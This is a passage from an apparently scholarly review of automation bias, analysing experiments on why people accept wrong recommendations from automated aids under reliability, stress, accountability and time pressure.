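Fixing the list in advance avoids the problem Easterbrook had with "central" cues, since nobody can decide afterwards that an unopened reading did not matter. Verification time is a cruder measure because it includes reading the diagnosis and choosing a repair, both of which get faster with practice. Neither measure records how a person interprets a reading.

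### The first wrong diagnosis

In the first of two experiments, 56 engineering students trained for about half a day and passed a test on the faults. Fourteen then worked without the aid. For the other 42, the aid named each fault, and for some students it also listed the necessary actions, or carried them out once the student confirmed. The experimenters told these 42 students that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable, and that they should check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. The aid gave 18 correct diagnoses over two hours and then a wrong one.

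Eighteen of the 42 students followed the wrong diagnosis, while 13 of the 14 students without the aid identified the same fault correctly, so the fault was not too difficult for people with this training. Workload does not explain the errors either, because students with the aid rated their workload lower than students without it did.

Most of the students had kept checking. While the aid was right, they opened 93.5% of the necessary readings on average, and this share did not fall significantly over the two hours. They increasingly ignored readings that were useful but not essential, which looks more like learning to check efficiently than carelessness. Their checks were less complete when checking took more work, at 97.6% for the simplest faults and 91.1% for the hardest. The students whose aid carried out the repairs itself were the most likely to skip the test adjustments.

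Complete checks often failed too. Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, seven had opened only some of the necessary readings, but 11 had opened all of them. If all 24 students who rejected the diagnosis had also opened all the necessary readings, then 35 of the 42 students made a complete check, so *c* in the earlier formula was 83%. Of those 35, 11 accepted the diagnosis anyway, so *d* was 31%. If some of the 24 reached the right answer after an incomplete check, *d* was higher. With *d* at 31%, getting all 42 students to open every necessary reading would have reduced errors only from 18 to about 13.

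Manzey and colleagues also compared how long students spent on each reading. Students who caught the error slowed down sharply when the readings contradicted the aid. Those who missed it kept the same pace, which suggested that they were looking without paying attention. But noticing the contradiction could have caused the slowdown, since people are likely to study a surprising number for longer. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment to find out what people knew when they made the error.

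### Not looking, not taking in and discounting

The second experiment used 88 engineering students and the version of the aid that carries out repairs. At the end of the session the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and the simulation stopped as soon as the student accepted or rejected it. The experimenters then asked which readings the student had opened and what those readings had shown. *Misuse of automation*, an earlier account of this experiment by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, reports that all the students had been told beforehand to always cross-check.

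Eleven of the 88 students followed the wrong diagnosis. Comparing the log with their answers separates three failures.

| Failure | Necessary readings in the log | What the student could report | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not looking | Some unopened | Not needed to identify this failure | 6 |
| Looking without taking in | All opened | Could not correctly report what they showed | 4 |
| Discounting | All opened | Knew that they contradicted the aid | 1 |

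Of these failures, only not looking appears in the log as a missing check. An experimenter who counts clicks will credit the other five students with proper checks, even though they made the same error. In the formula, not looking lowers *c*, while *d* rises both when students look without taking in the evidence and when they discount it. The four students who looked without taking in the evidence also fit neither of the categories that Jovchevski and colleagues proposed. They had consulted the contradictory evidence, unlike people with weak automation bias, but they were not aware of it, unlike people with strong automation bias.

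Three of those four students said the flow of nitrogen had been normal, as it would have been if the diagnosis were right, but it was much lower. The fourth could not recall how two readings were related. Among the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four failed to recall everything they had checked, so poor recall was closely linked to the error.

However, the students answered after they had decided, so a student might have seen the low flow and then remembered it as normal because that fitted the diagnosis. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found a similar distortion among pilots in airline-type cockpits, who sometimes remembered expected cues that had not been there when they described their decisions. The recall test therefore can't separate a failure of attention from a failure of memory. Asking people before they decide would not easily solve this, because the question would make them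 look again.

The relative frequency of the failures is also uncertain because there were so few cases. One case of discounting in 11 is compatible with a true share from almost nothing to about 41%. These students had practised with the readings for hours and had little reason to doubt them. A nurse who has seen a monitor give many false readings may be more willing to notice a contradiction and side with the software.

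### What people gain by relying on an aid

People rely heavily on an aid they know is imperfect partly because doing so often improves their results. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) published the flying-task experiment from Skitka's NASA report and concluded that students without the automated monitor outperformed students with it. That is true of the events on which the monitor failed, but Skitka reports that students with the monitor did better on the task as a whole.

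| Type of event | Average correct with the monitor | Average correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events the monitor handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 events it did not announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 events with a wrong recommendation | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The figure of about 6 comes from subtracting the other averages from the total. The monitor raised the students' accuracy by about 13 percentage points on events it handled correctly and lowered it by about 52 points on events where it failed. If all events matter equally and people rely on the monitor to the same extent, it improves their overall accuracy as long as it fails on fewer than about one event in five. The first AutoCAMS experiment gives nearly the same break-even point. When the aid was right, students using it were right almost every time, compared with 91% for students working alone. When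 it was wrong, 57% of the students using it were right, compared with 93% of those working alone.

People would probably rely less on an aid that failed that often, and shutting down a healthy engine could do more harm than a hundred slow responses to a gauge. Students could have done even better by using the monitor's announcements and glancing at the gauges each time. But someone who judges an aid by its overall results will usually find that it helps, even when it causes errors the person would not have made alone.

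The students' questionnaire answers fit this explanation. Those who thought following the monitor made them more accurate tended to make more errors of both kinds, and so did those who felt it had taken over some of their responsibility. The correlations were 0.44 with omission errors and about 0.6 with commission errors. The students answered after the experiment, so some may have been explaining their behaviour in hindsight.

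Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, found the same mixture of benefit and harm in pilots. Twenty-seven pilots flew 20 simulated approaches in which ice formed on the aircraft. Ice on the wings and ice on the tail require largely opposite responses, so confusing them is dangerous. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that indicated where the ice was, and nine had a command display that also recommended what to do.

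Both displays helped when they were accurate. When they were wrong, pilots using them did worse than pilots with no aid, especially if they had the command display or faced an unfamiliar kind of icing. Manzey and colleagues point out that the pilots could feel from the aircraft's motion that the display was wrong. They did not have to open anything to get this evidence, so failing to look is an unlikely explanation. They may have paid no attention to the feeling, trusted the display over it, or not known what it meant. The last possibility would explain why they did worse with unfamiliar icing.

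The pilots were also short of time, so their study is not a clean test of how unhurried people behave, although time pressure can't explain the differences between displays if all three groups faced it equally. The AutoCAMS results do not confirm that recommending an action increases errors. The wrong diagnosis misled six of the 14 students whose aid only named the fault, seven of the 14 whose aid also listed actions, and five of the 14 whose aid carried them out. Both studies had small groups, so either could be wrong about the difference between types of aid.

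### Parasuraman and Manzey's model

In 2010, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey proposed a model in which complacency and most automation bias result from how people distribute their attention. This depends partly on the person, because some people are more inclined than others to leave automation unmonitored, a trait called complacency potential. It also depends on the automation and the situation, because people have less reason to monitor a reliable aid and other tasks compete for their attention. They then look at fewer readings or take in less from each, which causes no obvious harm until the aid is wrong.

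Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019) summarise the evidence for this in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*. In one experiment, people who also had manual tasks to do monitored a highly reliable system less well than an unreliable one, but reliability made no difference when monitoring was their only task. Eye-tracking studies found that people who missed automation failures had looked less at the relevant part of the screen. Two research teams tried moving the monitoring task to the centre of the screen, but this did not solve the problem, so people do not neglect the automation merely because it is at the edge of their vision.

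If people shift attention from checking to their manual tasks, they should get better at those tasks. In AutoCAMS, students with the aid did become better at recording carbon dioxide on time, and students with the most automated version improved immediately, although that version also removed some of their work. In Skitka's experiment, students with the monitor tracked the target no better than students without it and reported just as much effort, so it is less certain that the attention people withdraw from checking goes to another task.

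The evidence on complacency potential is weaker. Merritt and colleagues asked 475 people online about their attitudes and how often they would monitor automation in imagined situations. People who thought monitoring was more important said they would do more of it, and the correlation between that attitude and complacency was −0.42. But both measures are self-reports, and the students in the AutoCAMS experiments also knew they were supposed to check.

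In the model, checking could decline over time through a feedback loop. Suppose a controller in a power station skips one check and nothing goes wrong. Skipping it saved a little effort and the aid now seems more trustworthy, so the controller is more likely to skip the next check. Each correct recommendation strengthens the habit, but a failure reduces the controller's trust and leads them to start checking again.

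The reversal depends on the controller discovering the failure. If an aid is wrong once in 100 recommendations, at random, someone who checks all of them still has a 37% chance of finding no errors in the first 100. Someone who checks half, and never learns about errors any other way, has a 61% chance. People who check less therefore tend to find fewer errors, which makes the aid look more reliable to them. In AutoCAMS the alarm stays red after a wrong repair, so people discover their mistake almost at once. A doctor may take weeks to learn that the software was wrong, or may never learn it.

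### The effect of experiencing a failure

The second AutoCAMS experiment tested both parts of this loop. Half of the students encountered a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. In both groups, the aid then gave some students five correct diagnoses and others 20 before the final wrong one.

Among the students who worked through 20 correct diagnoses, those who had experienced a failure opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for the others. Reichenbach and colleagues found that a single failure reduced the students' trust in the aid, and that their trust recovered after about 20 correct diagnoses. Their checking stayed at its high level throughout, which is another case in which reliance did not change along with trust.

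Across all four groups, two of the 44 students with an earlier failure followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 without one. If the earlier failure made no difference, the chance of a split at least this uneven would be about 5% by an exact test. The table shows the short and long sessions separately.

| Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | Errors without an earlier failure | Errors after an earlier failure |
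|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Nearly all the benefit came from the short sessions, where the earlier failure was recent. After 20 correct diagnoses, the two groups made almost the same number of errors, even though they still differed in how much they checked. Perhaps the students kept opening the readings but took in less of what they saw. The numbers are far too small to establish this, but they give reason to doubt that one failure protects people for long.

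The results don't support the idea that success gradually makes people careless. If it did, students who had seen 20 correct diagnoses should have made more errors than students who had seen five. Among students without an earlier failure, the group that had seen 20 made fewer errors, three compared with six, but this difference could easily be due to chance. Students also did not check significantly less as the session went on. Manzey and colleagues suggest that the decline might take months, in which case a two-hour experiment would miss it.

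### Warnings

Warning people that an aid can fail seems to prompt less checking than letting them experience a failure. Every student with the AutoCAMS aid had received such a warning, and many still followed the wrong diagnosis.

In a second experiment with the simulated flying task, Skitka compared several kinds of instruction. Some students were told that they could verify the monitor's recommendations, and others that they must. A third group also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. For half of the students in each group, the word "Verify" appeared with every recommendation.

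Neither the order to verify nor the word on the screen significantly reduced errors. Students who had learned about the errors followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong recommendations, compared with 3.84 for those with the usual instructions and 3.31 for those who only had the order to verify. But they missed as many unannounced events as the others. People are reminded to check when they see a recommendation, but not when the monitor fails to announce an event.

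Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, tested a warning for people using an AI hiring system. They had 93 people, mostly psychology students, choose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. A dashboard rated the applicants but overrated two and underrated another. Participants could find these mistakes only by opening each applicant's page. The researchers warned one group that similar systems sometimes made errors and told them to check all the relevant information.

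The warning increased checking and confidence without clearly improving decisions. On the first job, the warned group opened an average of 15.2 pages of detailed information, compared with 8.3 for the group with basic instructions. They chose slightly more of the right applicants (4.39 out of five, compared with 4.10), but the difference was not significant, and on the second job they chose slightly fewer. They still rated their own decisions more highly.

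Across all participants, those who opened more of the detailed pages chose better, with correlations of 0.49 on the first job and 0.34 on the second. These correlations do not show that extra checking would have helped everyone, because more conscientious or capable people may both check more and decide better. The task also left little room for improvement, since even the group with basic instructions chose more than four of the five right applicants.

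### Accountability and a second person

Employers often try to encourage checking by making one person responsible for the decision. Kupfer and colleagues told another group that data-protection law made them responsible and that they would have to justify their choices. These participants reported feeling more responsible than the others, but they didn't check significantly more or choose better applicants.

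Making pilots accountable also had no significant effect in the experiment by Mosier, Skitka and Heers. But pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and use of the automation double-checked more and made fewer errors, whether or not the experimenters had made them accountable. Those pilots may simply have been more careful already, in which case telling others they are accountable would not make them equally careful.

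In Skitka and colleagues' *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), students who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions did make fewer automation-related errors. The effect of accountability may therefore depend on what people have to answer for. Someone who expects questions about accuracy has a reason to look at the gauges, but a general statement of responsibility gives them no guidance on what to do differently. This would fit the results from the hiring task, but no experiment has directly compared the two approaches in that task.

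In Skitka's second experiment, which Skitka, Mosier and Burdick later published, students working in pairs made as many errors of both kinds as students working alone. Forty-eight students worked alone and another 96 worked in pairs. In each pair, the pilot tracked the target and pressed the buttons, while the co-pilot helped to watch for events.

On average, students missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events, or 31%. If two people each missed 31% independently, both would miss the same event less than 10% of the time, or about 0.6 of the six. An experiment this large would very probably have detected an improvement of that size. The co-pilots evidently did not provide an independent check, either because they relied on the same monitor or because they left the watching to the pilot. They also had 75 multiplication problems to solve, so they may have looked at the gauges only occasionally.

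## How could stress lead from narrowed attention to unchecked acceptance?

Calm people already accept some wrong recommendations, so the stress hypothesis has to explain why frightened people would accept more of them. Narrowed attention does not explain this by itself. It means that people use fewer cues, but those could be the instruments or the automated aid. Getting from fewer cues to unchecked acceptance takes four premises:

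1. Acute stress reduces the range of cues a person uses, starting with the peripheral ones.
2. The automated recommendation is a central cue, so the person keeps using it.
3. The independent evidence is peripheral, so the person stops using it.
4. The person acts on the cues that remain, and so accepts the recommendation.

If all four premises are true, stress lowers *c*, the chance of a cross-check, and people accept more wrong recommendations. Premises 2 and 3 depend heavily on the workplace, so the argument could hold in one control room but not in another.

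### Do stressed people use fewer cues?

The evidence for premise 1 is mixed, and the best objection is that stressed people sometimes combine information as well as unstressed people do. In *Bayesian decision-making under stress-preserved weighting of prior and likelihood information*, participants guessed a target's position from what they knew of earlier positions and from unclear visual information about the current one. One group first went through a stressful procedure. The researchers expected this group to rely more on the visual information, but found no effect of stress on the average weight people gave it.

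Comparing a recommendation with a gauge also means combining two sources, so this result is a reason to doubt that stress always removes one of them. But these participants did not have to look for either source, and the stressful procedure came before the task. Bode, Jiwa and colleagues (2023), in *Non-instrumental information seeking is resistant to acute stress*, found that stress did not change how much people would pay to learn the result of a small lottery early. Since the information could not affect the result, this shows that people stay curious under stress, which is not quite the same as checking.

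### Which cue is central?

Whether a recommendation is central depends on the person's priorities. Premise 2 sounds plausible because a recommendation often arrives with an alarm, is short, and answers the question the person is asking, but these features don't make it central. A flight engineer may think that the engine temperatures matter most and the program's advice is secondary. Narrowing would then make the engineer read the temperatures and ignore the advice. The engineer would accept fewer wrong recommendations and miss more correct ones.

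So the narrowing hypothesis does not predict over-reliance in general. It predicts that stress strengthens whichever preference the person already has.

Instructions can change the preference, because people protect whichever task they have been told to prioritise. *Evidence accumulation modelling in the wild* (Boag, Strickland and colleagues, 2022) reviews experiments in which people judged whether two aircraft would come too close while also remembering to respond differently to certain aircraft. Time pressure and the memory task both made the judgements worse, but less so when people were told to put the judgements first. Nobody was under threat in these experiments.

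The table shows how layout, training and habit could each make one source or the other central.

| | Recommendation is central | Instruments are central |
|---|---|---|
| Display layout | The advice fills the main screen, and readings take several clicks | The readings fill the main screen, and the advice is on another page |
| Training | Trainees practise carrying out the advice quickly | Trainees make their own diagnosis before seeing the advice |
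| Habit | The operator has accepted hundreds of correct recommendations | The operator scans the instruments before every action |
| Prediction under stress | The operator drops the readings and accepts more wrong advice | The operator drops the advice and misses more correct warnings |

Training and display design can direct a stressed pilot's attention to different places. A pilot may have learned to scan the gauges, while the cockpit displays the automated advice in bright letters straight ahead. Hockey's experiments with noise suggest that the pilot's priorities would matter more than the position of the letters. In Arnsten's account of how stress affects the prefrontal cortex, however, behaviour comes to depend more on what is conspicuous or well practised. The pilot would then keep scanning if they had done it thousands of times, but perhaps not if they knew it only as a rule from a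 training course.

The content of the recommendation may also matter. *Under Threat, Weaker Evidence Is Required to Reach Undesirable Conclusions* reports that people who felt threatened needed less evidence to conclude that they were in a bad situation, because they gave each piece of bad news more weight. A frightened pilot would therefore be more likely to believe an aid that reports a fire. If the aid reports that all is well while one gauge looks wrong, the pilot may favor the gauge instead. Experiments in which the aid always reports a problem would not show this difference.

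The best objection to premise 3 is that evidence that could get someone out of danger is not peripheral to that person. Cornsweet's participants used a distant light more under threat of shock because it helped them respond in time. A defender can fairly reply that a reading seems useful only to someone who thinks the aid might be wrong, but then the premise applies only to aids that people already consider reliable. Calm people also have less reason to check those aids, so an experiment would need a calm group using the same aid to show that stress made a difference.

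### What people do with the remaining cues

Premise 4 assumes that someone left with only the recommendation will follow it. A person could also wait, ask a colleague, or refuse to act without more information. Which of these amounts to acceptance depends on the system. An operator who freezes has accepted a pump shutdown if the program will go ahead unless the operator objects within a minute, but not if the program needs the operator's confirmation.

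If stressed people fall back on whichever response takes the least work, as Doroc's participants may have done when they ran out of time, designers can influence the result by changing which response is easiest. With many automated aids, the easiest response is to press "accept".

### A check that needs four readings

Even a small loss of attention can matter if a check has several parts. Suppose a program in a ship's engine room diagnoses faults and is wrong one time in 20. To verify a diagnosis, the engineer must open four readings. The engineer opens each one with probability 0.95 when calm and 0.75 under stress. These figures are invented.

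If opening one reading does not affect the chance of opening another, the engineer opens all four 81% of the time when calm (0.95⁴) and 32% of the time under stress (0.75⁴). Suppose also that the engineer always catches a wrong diagnosis after seeing all four readings, and always accepts it after missing any of them. Writing *p* for the chance of opening each reading,

share of all decisions that accept a wrong output = 0.05 × (1 − *p*⁴)

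The program makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 diagnoses. The engineer accepts about 9 of those mistakes when calm and 34 under stress, or about 0.9% and 3.4% of all diagnoses.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the engineer needs every reading. The table shows the result if a single reading can expose the mistake.

| What exposes a wrong diagnosis | Wrong outputs accepted, calm | Wrong outputs accepted, stressed |
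|---|---|---|
| All four readings together | 0.9% of decisions | 3.4% of decisions |
| One particular reading | 0.25% | 1.25% |
| Any one of the four | 0.00003% | 0.02% |

When any single reading is enough to reveal an error, the stressed engineer accepts a wrong output about once in 5,000 decisions. Stress still multiplies the errors, but they are so rare that an employer might never see one. Making each reading informative on its own could therefore do more good than persuading engineers to open a few more readings.

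The independence assumption is doubtful, especially if the narrowing hypothesis is right, because people would then drop the least important cue first. An engineer who always opened the same three readings and never the fourth would open 75% of the readings but never complete a check that needed all four. That engineer would accept every wrong diagnosis, which is 5% of decisions. An engineer who opened all four readings three times out of four, and none the rest of the time, would also average 75% but would accept wrong diagnoses in only 1.25% of decisions. An experimenter who reports only the average share of readings opened cannot distinguish these two engineers.

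An engineer may also open all the necessary readings and still accept a wrong output. If 31% of complete checks failed in this way, roughly the rate in the first AutoCAMS experiment, the engineer who needs all four readings would accept wrong outputs in 2.2% of decisions when calm and 3.9% under stress. Stress would then less than double the errors, because many would happen after a complete check.

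### Working memory as a rival explanation

Stress could reduce checking without narrowing attention, for example by reducing working memory. The engineer would then have the most trouble with checks that involve holding several numbers in mind, even if those checks were the most important. The click log might show that the engineer opened readings twice after forgetting them. More time would help somewhat, particularly if the engineer could write the numbers down.

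If a shortage of working memory were a common cause of unchecked acceptance, other demands on memory should cause it too. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* tested this with software that warns of prescribing errors. People missed errors when the software gave no alert, and they acted on alerts that were wrong, but neither interruptions nor more complex tasks affected how often they made these mistakes. This is evidence against a simple version of the explanation, but it doesn't rule out an effect of threat, which could disrupt memory more than an interruption does.

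### When a check costs more than it saves

People might also skip a check because it is not worth the trouble. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who can do a task alone, hand it to an AI system, or hand it over and verify the result. In a simplified form of their model, a check is worth making if

*e* × *h* × *g* > *k*

Here *e* is the chance that the aid is wrong, *h* is the chance that the check catches the mistake, *g* is what the person gains by correcting it, and *k* is what the person loses by checking. The gain *g* equals the difference in value between success and failure, multiplied by the chance that the person gets the task right, minus what the person loses by redoing the work.

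If each of the four readings takes ten seconds to open and study, a complete check takes 40 seconds. The program is wrong once in 20 times and a complete check always catches the mistake, so checking saves time on average only if correcting a wrong diagnosis saves more than 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. The engineer should therefore accept the diagnosis unchecked when the fault wastes five minutes, even though one in 20 such diagnoses will be wrong, but should always check it when the fault could start a fire.

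An emergency can change both sides of the inequality. Mistakes become more serious, which raises *g*, but a 40-second delay may also do more damage, which raises *k*. If *k* rises more, even a clear-headed engineer will check less. The engineer and the employer may also disagree about which checks are worthwhile. With the default values that Huang and colleagues use and a worker of medium efficiency, catching an error is worth 8 units to the worker and almost 19 to the employer. Some workers will therefore skip checks that their employer would want, even without bias or panic.

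There is good evidence that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. People accepted fewer wrong answers when the AI's explanation was easier to check and when a correct answer paid more. Explanations made no difference for easy mazes, presumably because checking the explanation saved little work. Searching less is not always a mistake. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, people took an average of 15.85 steps to gather information with an aid and 20.01 without one, yet they were more accurate with it.

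An incomplete check may be worse than none. *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (2013) considers a person who chooses which advice to accept but cannot tell good advice from bad. If the aid is right 95% of the time and the person 85%, always accepting the advice gives the right answer 95% of the time, while accepting half of it at random gives the right answer 90% of the time. The argument applies to an engineer who has seen only three of the four readings needed to reveal an error, but not to a check that can expose one.

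If three readings are worthless without the fourth, an engineer who sensibly weighs the effort of checking against its value will open either all four or none, while an engineer whose attention is narrowing should lose them one at a time. When each check has some value by itself, the sensible engineer should drop the least valuable first. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) derives this rule for AI agents that have limited resources for checking and use the same amount on each check. People who rank readings by how likely they are to expose an error would then drop them in the same order whether they were weighing effort or their attention was narrowing. To distinguish the two, an experiment would have to make a valuable reading hard to open and a less valuable one easy.

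### Changed trust

Stress might also change how much people trust the aid. In the inequality, someone who trusts the aid more believes that *e* is smaller, so fewer checks seem worthwhile. Greater trust could also raise *d*, the chance of accepting a wrong recommendation after checking it, if the person sees a contradictory reading and blames the sensor. It is less clear why stress would make an aid seem more accurate. People may instead lose confidence in themselves. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* found that when tasks were difficult, people sought an aid's help more and were more influenced by it, so stress could have a similar effect if it made a task feel harder.

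When people in an experiment show high trust and do little checking, the lack of checking may have come first. In a simulation from *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026), users who accept an AI system's answers unchecked form an overly favourable impression of it. Stress could therefore reduce checking for some other reason, with trust rising afterwards. Asking people how much they trust the system before, during and after the threat would help establish the order.

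The table sets out what each explanation predicts.

| Explanation | Which checks people drop | Order | Does more time restore them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowed attention | Readings they consider less important | Lowest priority first | Not much while the threat lasts |
| Reduced working memory | Comparisons that involve holding several things in mind | Most demanding first | Partly, especially with written notes |
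| Sensible economy | Checks that cost more than they are expected to save | Least saving for the cost first | Yes, if time was the main cost |
| Changed trust | Checks on the aid they now trust more | No fixed order | No, unless they change their mind about the aid |

Keinan found that people under threat cut their search short even without a time limit, which a shortage of time alone does not easily explain. Stopping early could still have been a sensible choice if waiting was unpleasant.

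### Is the aid an advisor or a trigger?

A computational model developed by Luke Strickland and colleagues uses people's choices and response times to estimate how advice influences a decision, which counting checks does not show. In the model, evidence for each possible answer builds up until the evidence for one reaches a threshold, and the person gives that answer. Advice can slow the build-up of evidence for the answer it opposes. The aid then acts as an advisor, because the person still needs evidence from the task to reach any answer. Advice can also add evidence directly to the answer it recommends. If it adds enough, the aid becomes a trigger, and the person can respond without using evidence from the task.

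In a simplified example, an air traffic controller has to decide whether two aircraft are safe or in conflict, and either answer needs 10 units of evidence. The aircraft are safe, and their positions and speeds provide 5 units a second for "safe" and 2 for "conflict", but the automated aid recommends "conflict".

| Effect of the advice | Time to reach "safe" | Time to reach "conflict" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
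| None | 2.0 seconds | 5.0 seconds | Safe |
| Takes 2 units a second from "safe" | 3.3 seconds | 5.0 seconds | Safe, but slower |
| Adds 4 units a second to "conflict" | 2.0 seconds | 1.7 seconds | Conflict |
| Adds 4 units a second to "conflict", and the controller ignores the aircraft | Never | 2.5 seconds | Conflict |

In the full model the rates vary from one decision to the next, so an advisor can cause errors too.

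In *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse*, Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues fitted the model to data from 24 people. Each person made 2,400 such decisions, half of them with an aid that was right 90% of the time. Accuracy was 89% without the aid, 94% when its advice was right and 73% when it was wrong. People who correctly overruled the aid took 2.48 seconds, compared with 2.02 seconds for matching decisions without it. Correct advice did not make them faster. In the model, most of the aid's effect came from slowing the answer that opposed its advice, so people used the aid mainly as an advisor.

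The design encouraged this because the advice appeared beside the aircraft's data, so people did not have to search for independent evidence, and because the penalty for accepting wrong advice was nine times the penalty for rejecting correct advice. In a later experiment, *Automated decision aids* (2023), Strickland, Boag and colleagues varied the aid's reliability. People used a 75% reliable aid mainly as an advisor, but a 95% reliable aid added evidence directly for the answer it recommended. This direct effect was larger in people who trusted the aid more.

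An experimenter could compare the explanations by threatening half the participants with shocks while giving everyone the same aircraft, advice and deadline. If attention narrows around the aid, the aircraft data should contribute less to the decision while the advice keeps its influence. If attention narrows around the aircraft data, the advice should lose influence instead. Reduced working memory should also make people worse at using the aircraft data, especially for aircraft pairs that take more calculation, so the experimenter would have to vary the priority of the information and the difficulty of the calculation separately.

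If people are economizing sensibly, they should mainly lower their threshold when delay is harmful. Boag and colleagues report that people lowered their thresholds in every study they reviewed that increased time pressure. The threshold should rise again with more time or a larger penalty for mistakes. If trust has changed, the direct effect of the advice should grow along with people's ratings of the aid.

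Each measure has more than one possible explanation. A person making a sensible trade-off would also let an aid trigger the response if it was more accurate than they were. Wariness can also affect the threshold. In *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* (van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues, 2025), 46 people judged X-rays with advice that supposedly came from an AI system or from other participants. They took 90 milliseconds longer when the advice was labeled as the AI's, but agreed with it just as often. In the model, a higher threshold accounted for the delay, with no change in how quickly evidence built up.

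There is already one result on memory. In *An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling*, Strickland, Boag and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which every participant made such decisions both with and without an extra task, which was to remember to respond differently to certain call signs. If memory load made an aid's advice trigger responses directly, the direct effect of the advice should have been larger with the extra task. It was smaller, and the data were about 15 times as likely if the task made a difference as if it made none. However, remembering call signs is a poor substitute for fear, and the direct effect was not clearly different from zero with or without the task.

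The method also suits short, similar checks best. It needs hundreds of similar decisions from each person, and Boag and colleagues found that it works for decisions lasting up to about ten seconds. Opening four readings one after another takes an engineer longer and is less uniform. An experimenter would still need a log of clicks to find out whether the engineer looked at the evidence, and could then use the model on short decisions to estimate how much weight the engineer gave the evidence against the advice.

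## Do people check automated advice less when time is short?

A deadline can prevent a check without affecting anyone's attention. If a ship's engineer needs four readings to verify a diagnosis and each takes ten seconds, there is time for only two in 25 seconds. If a mistake shows only when all four are read together, even a calm engineer cannot find it. So less checking under a deadline is not in itself evidence of narrowed attention. People would have to check less than the time allows, for example by opening one reading and leaving 15 seconds unused.

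An engineer can also hurry, spending six seconds on each reading to fit in all four, but may take in less from each. In the formula for accepting wrong recommendations, dropping readings lowers *c*, the chance of a cross-check, and rushing them may raise *d*, the chance of going along with the aid after checking. Both should reduce accuracy. *Time pressure and reward value’s influence on visual search performance and behavior*, which surveys earlier experiments, reports that people searching images under time pressure consistently trade accuracy for speed. An aid might make up for that loss, but it might also lead hurried people to stop looking.

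### Severe limits and a reliable aid

Rice and Keller reported in 2009 that people can make better use of a good aid when they are rushed. According to Tunstall and Rice's summary of the finding in *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (2013), people with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid's recommendation and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Under time pressure, they tended to comply, and they equalled or beat the aid. The deadline apparently helped by leaving them less opportunity to overrule good advice.

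Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009), in *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, varied the deadline and the aid's reliability in a simulated search for targets from an unmanned aircraft. People under time pressure were more likely to depend on the aid. This improved overall performance when the aid was highly reliable, but time pressure made performance worse when reliability was low. A deadline also shortens people's own search, so some of that loss would have occurred without the extra dependence, and the result doesn't show how much.

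A follow-up by Rice's group offers better evidence about the cause. In *Retention of a time pressure heuristic in a target identification task* (2010), 72 students at New Mexico State University used a 95% reliable aid to look for targets in two sessions. Each student was rushed in both sessions, only the first, only the second, or neither. Students who had been rushed in the first session did just as well in the second with or without a deadline, and they kept complying with the aid even when they had time to overrule it.

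Narrowed attention does not explain this well, since attention should widen again when the pressure ends. The students seem to have learned that agreeing with the aid worked, which was reasonable when it was right 95% of the time. But this also suggests that a habit formed under a deadline can outlast it. Nurses who stopped checking automated advice on a rushed ward may not start again when the hospital hires more staff.

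Tunstall and Rice then varied how hard the targets were to find. Time pressure was less beneficial with easy targets, presumably because people can find them with a quick look and so gain less from the aid. In all these experiments, the evidence for reliance comes from people's answers, so it is unclear whether someone who agreed with the aid inspected the whole image first or none of it.

### A record of hurried searching

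In *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, Rieger and Manzey recorded how participants inspected a simulated medical image for target letters. Participants had to move the mouse over the image to uncover it. One experiment varied the time pressure from trial to trial, and another varied it between blocks of trials. Participants became worse at telling images with a target from images without one when they had less time and no aid, but not when they had a highly reliable aid.

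People uncovered less of the image under time pressure, and less when they had the aid. Rieger and Manzey take this as a sign that people followed the aid without checking its recommendations thoroughly. But people can't have followed it every time, because those using the aid did worse than the aid would have done alone, however much time they had.

This measure is close to *c*, like the click log in AutoCAMS. But people without an aid, who have no recommendation to check, also search less when rushed. To show that a deadline makes people rely on an aid, a study would have to find that the deadline reduces searching more when the aid is present than when it is absent.

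Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, tested whether people check automated advice less when time is short and found no such effect. They analysed data from 45 people without screening experience, who looked for guns and knives in X-ray images of bags. Each person had either five or ten seconds per bag throughout, and worked half the time with an automated aid and half without. The whole image appeared for a fifth of a second and then turned grey, apart from a movable window that showed about a sixteenth of it. The aid's advice came before the image and was right 85% of the time. In each block of 60 bags, the aid raised eight false alarms and missed one weapon.

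People given ten seconds to search an image of a bag for a weapon were right 90.4% of the time, compared with 83.7% for people given five. On average, the aid lowered accuracy slightly, from 88.3% to 86.3%. When a bag held no weapon, both time pressure and the aid made people stop searching sooner. But time pressure and the aid did not interact significantly on any measure, including accuracy and how much of the image people uncovered. With only 45 people, the experiment could have missed a modest interaction, but it doesn't support the idea that a deadline alone makes people rely more on an aid.

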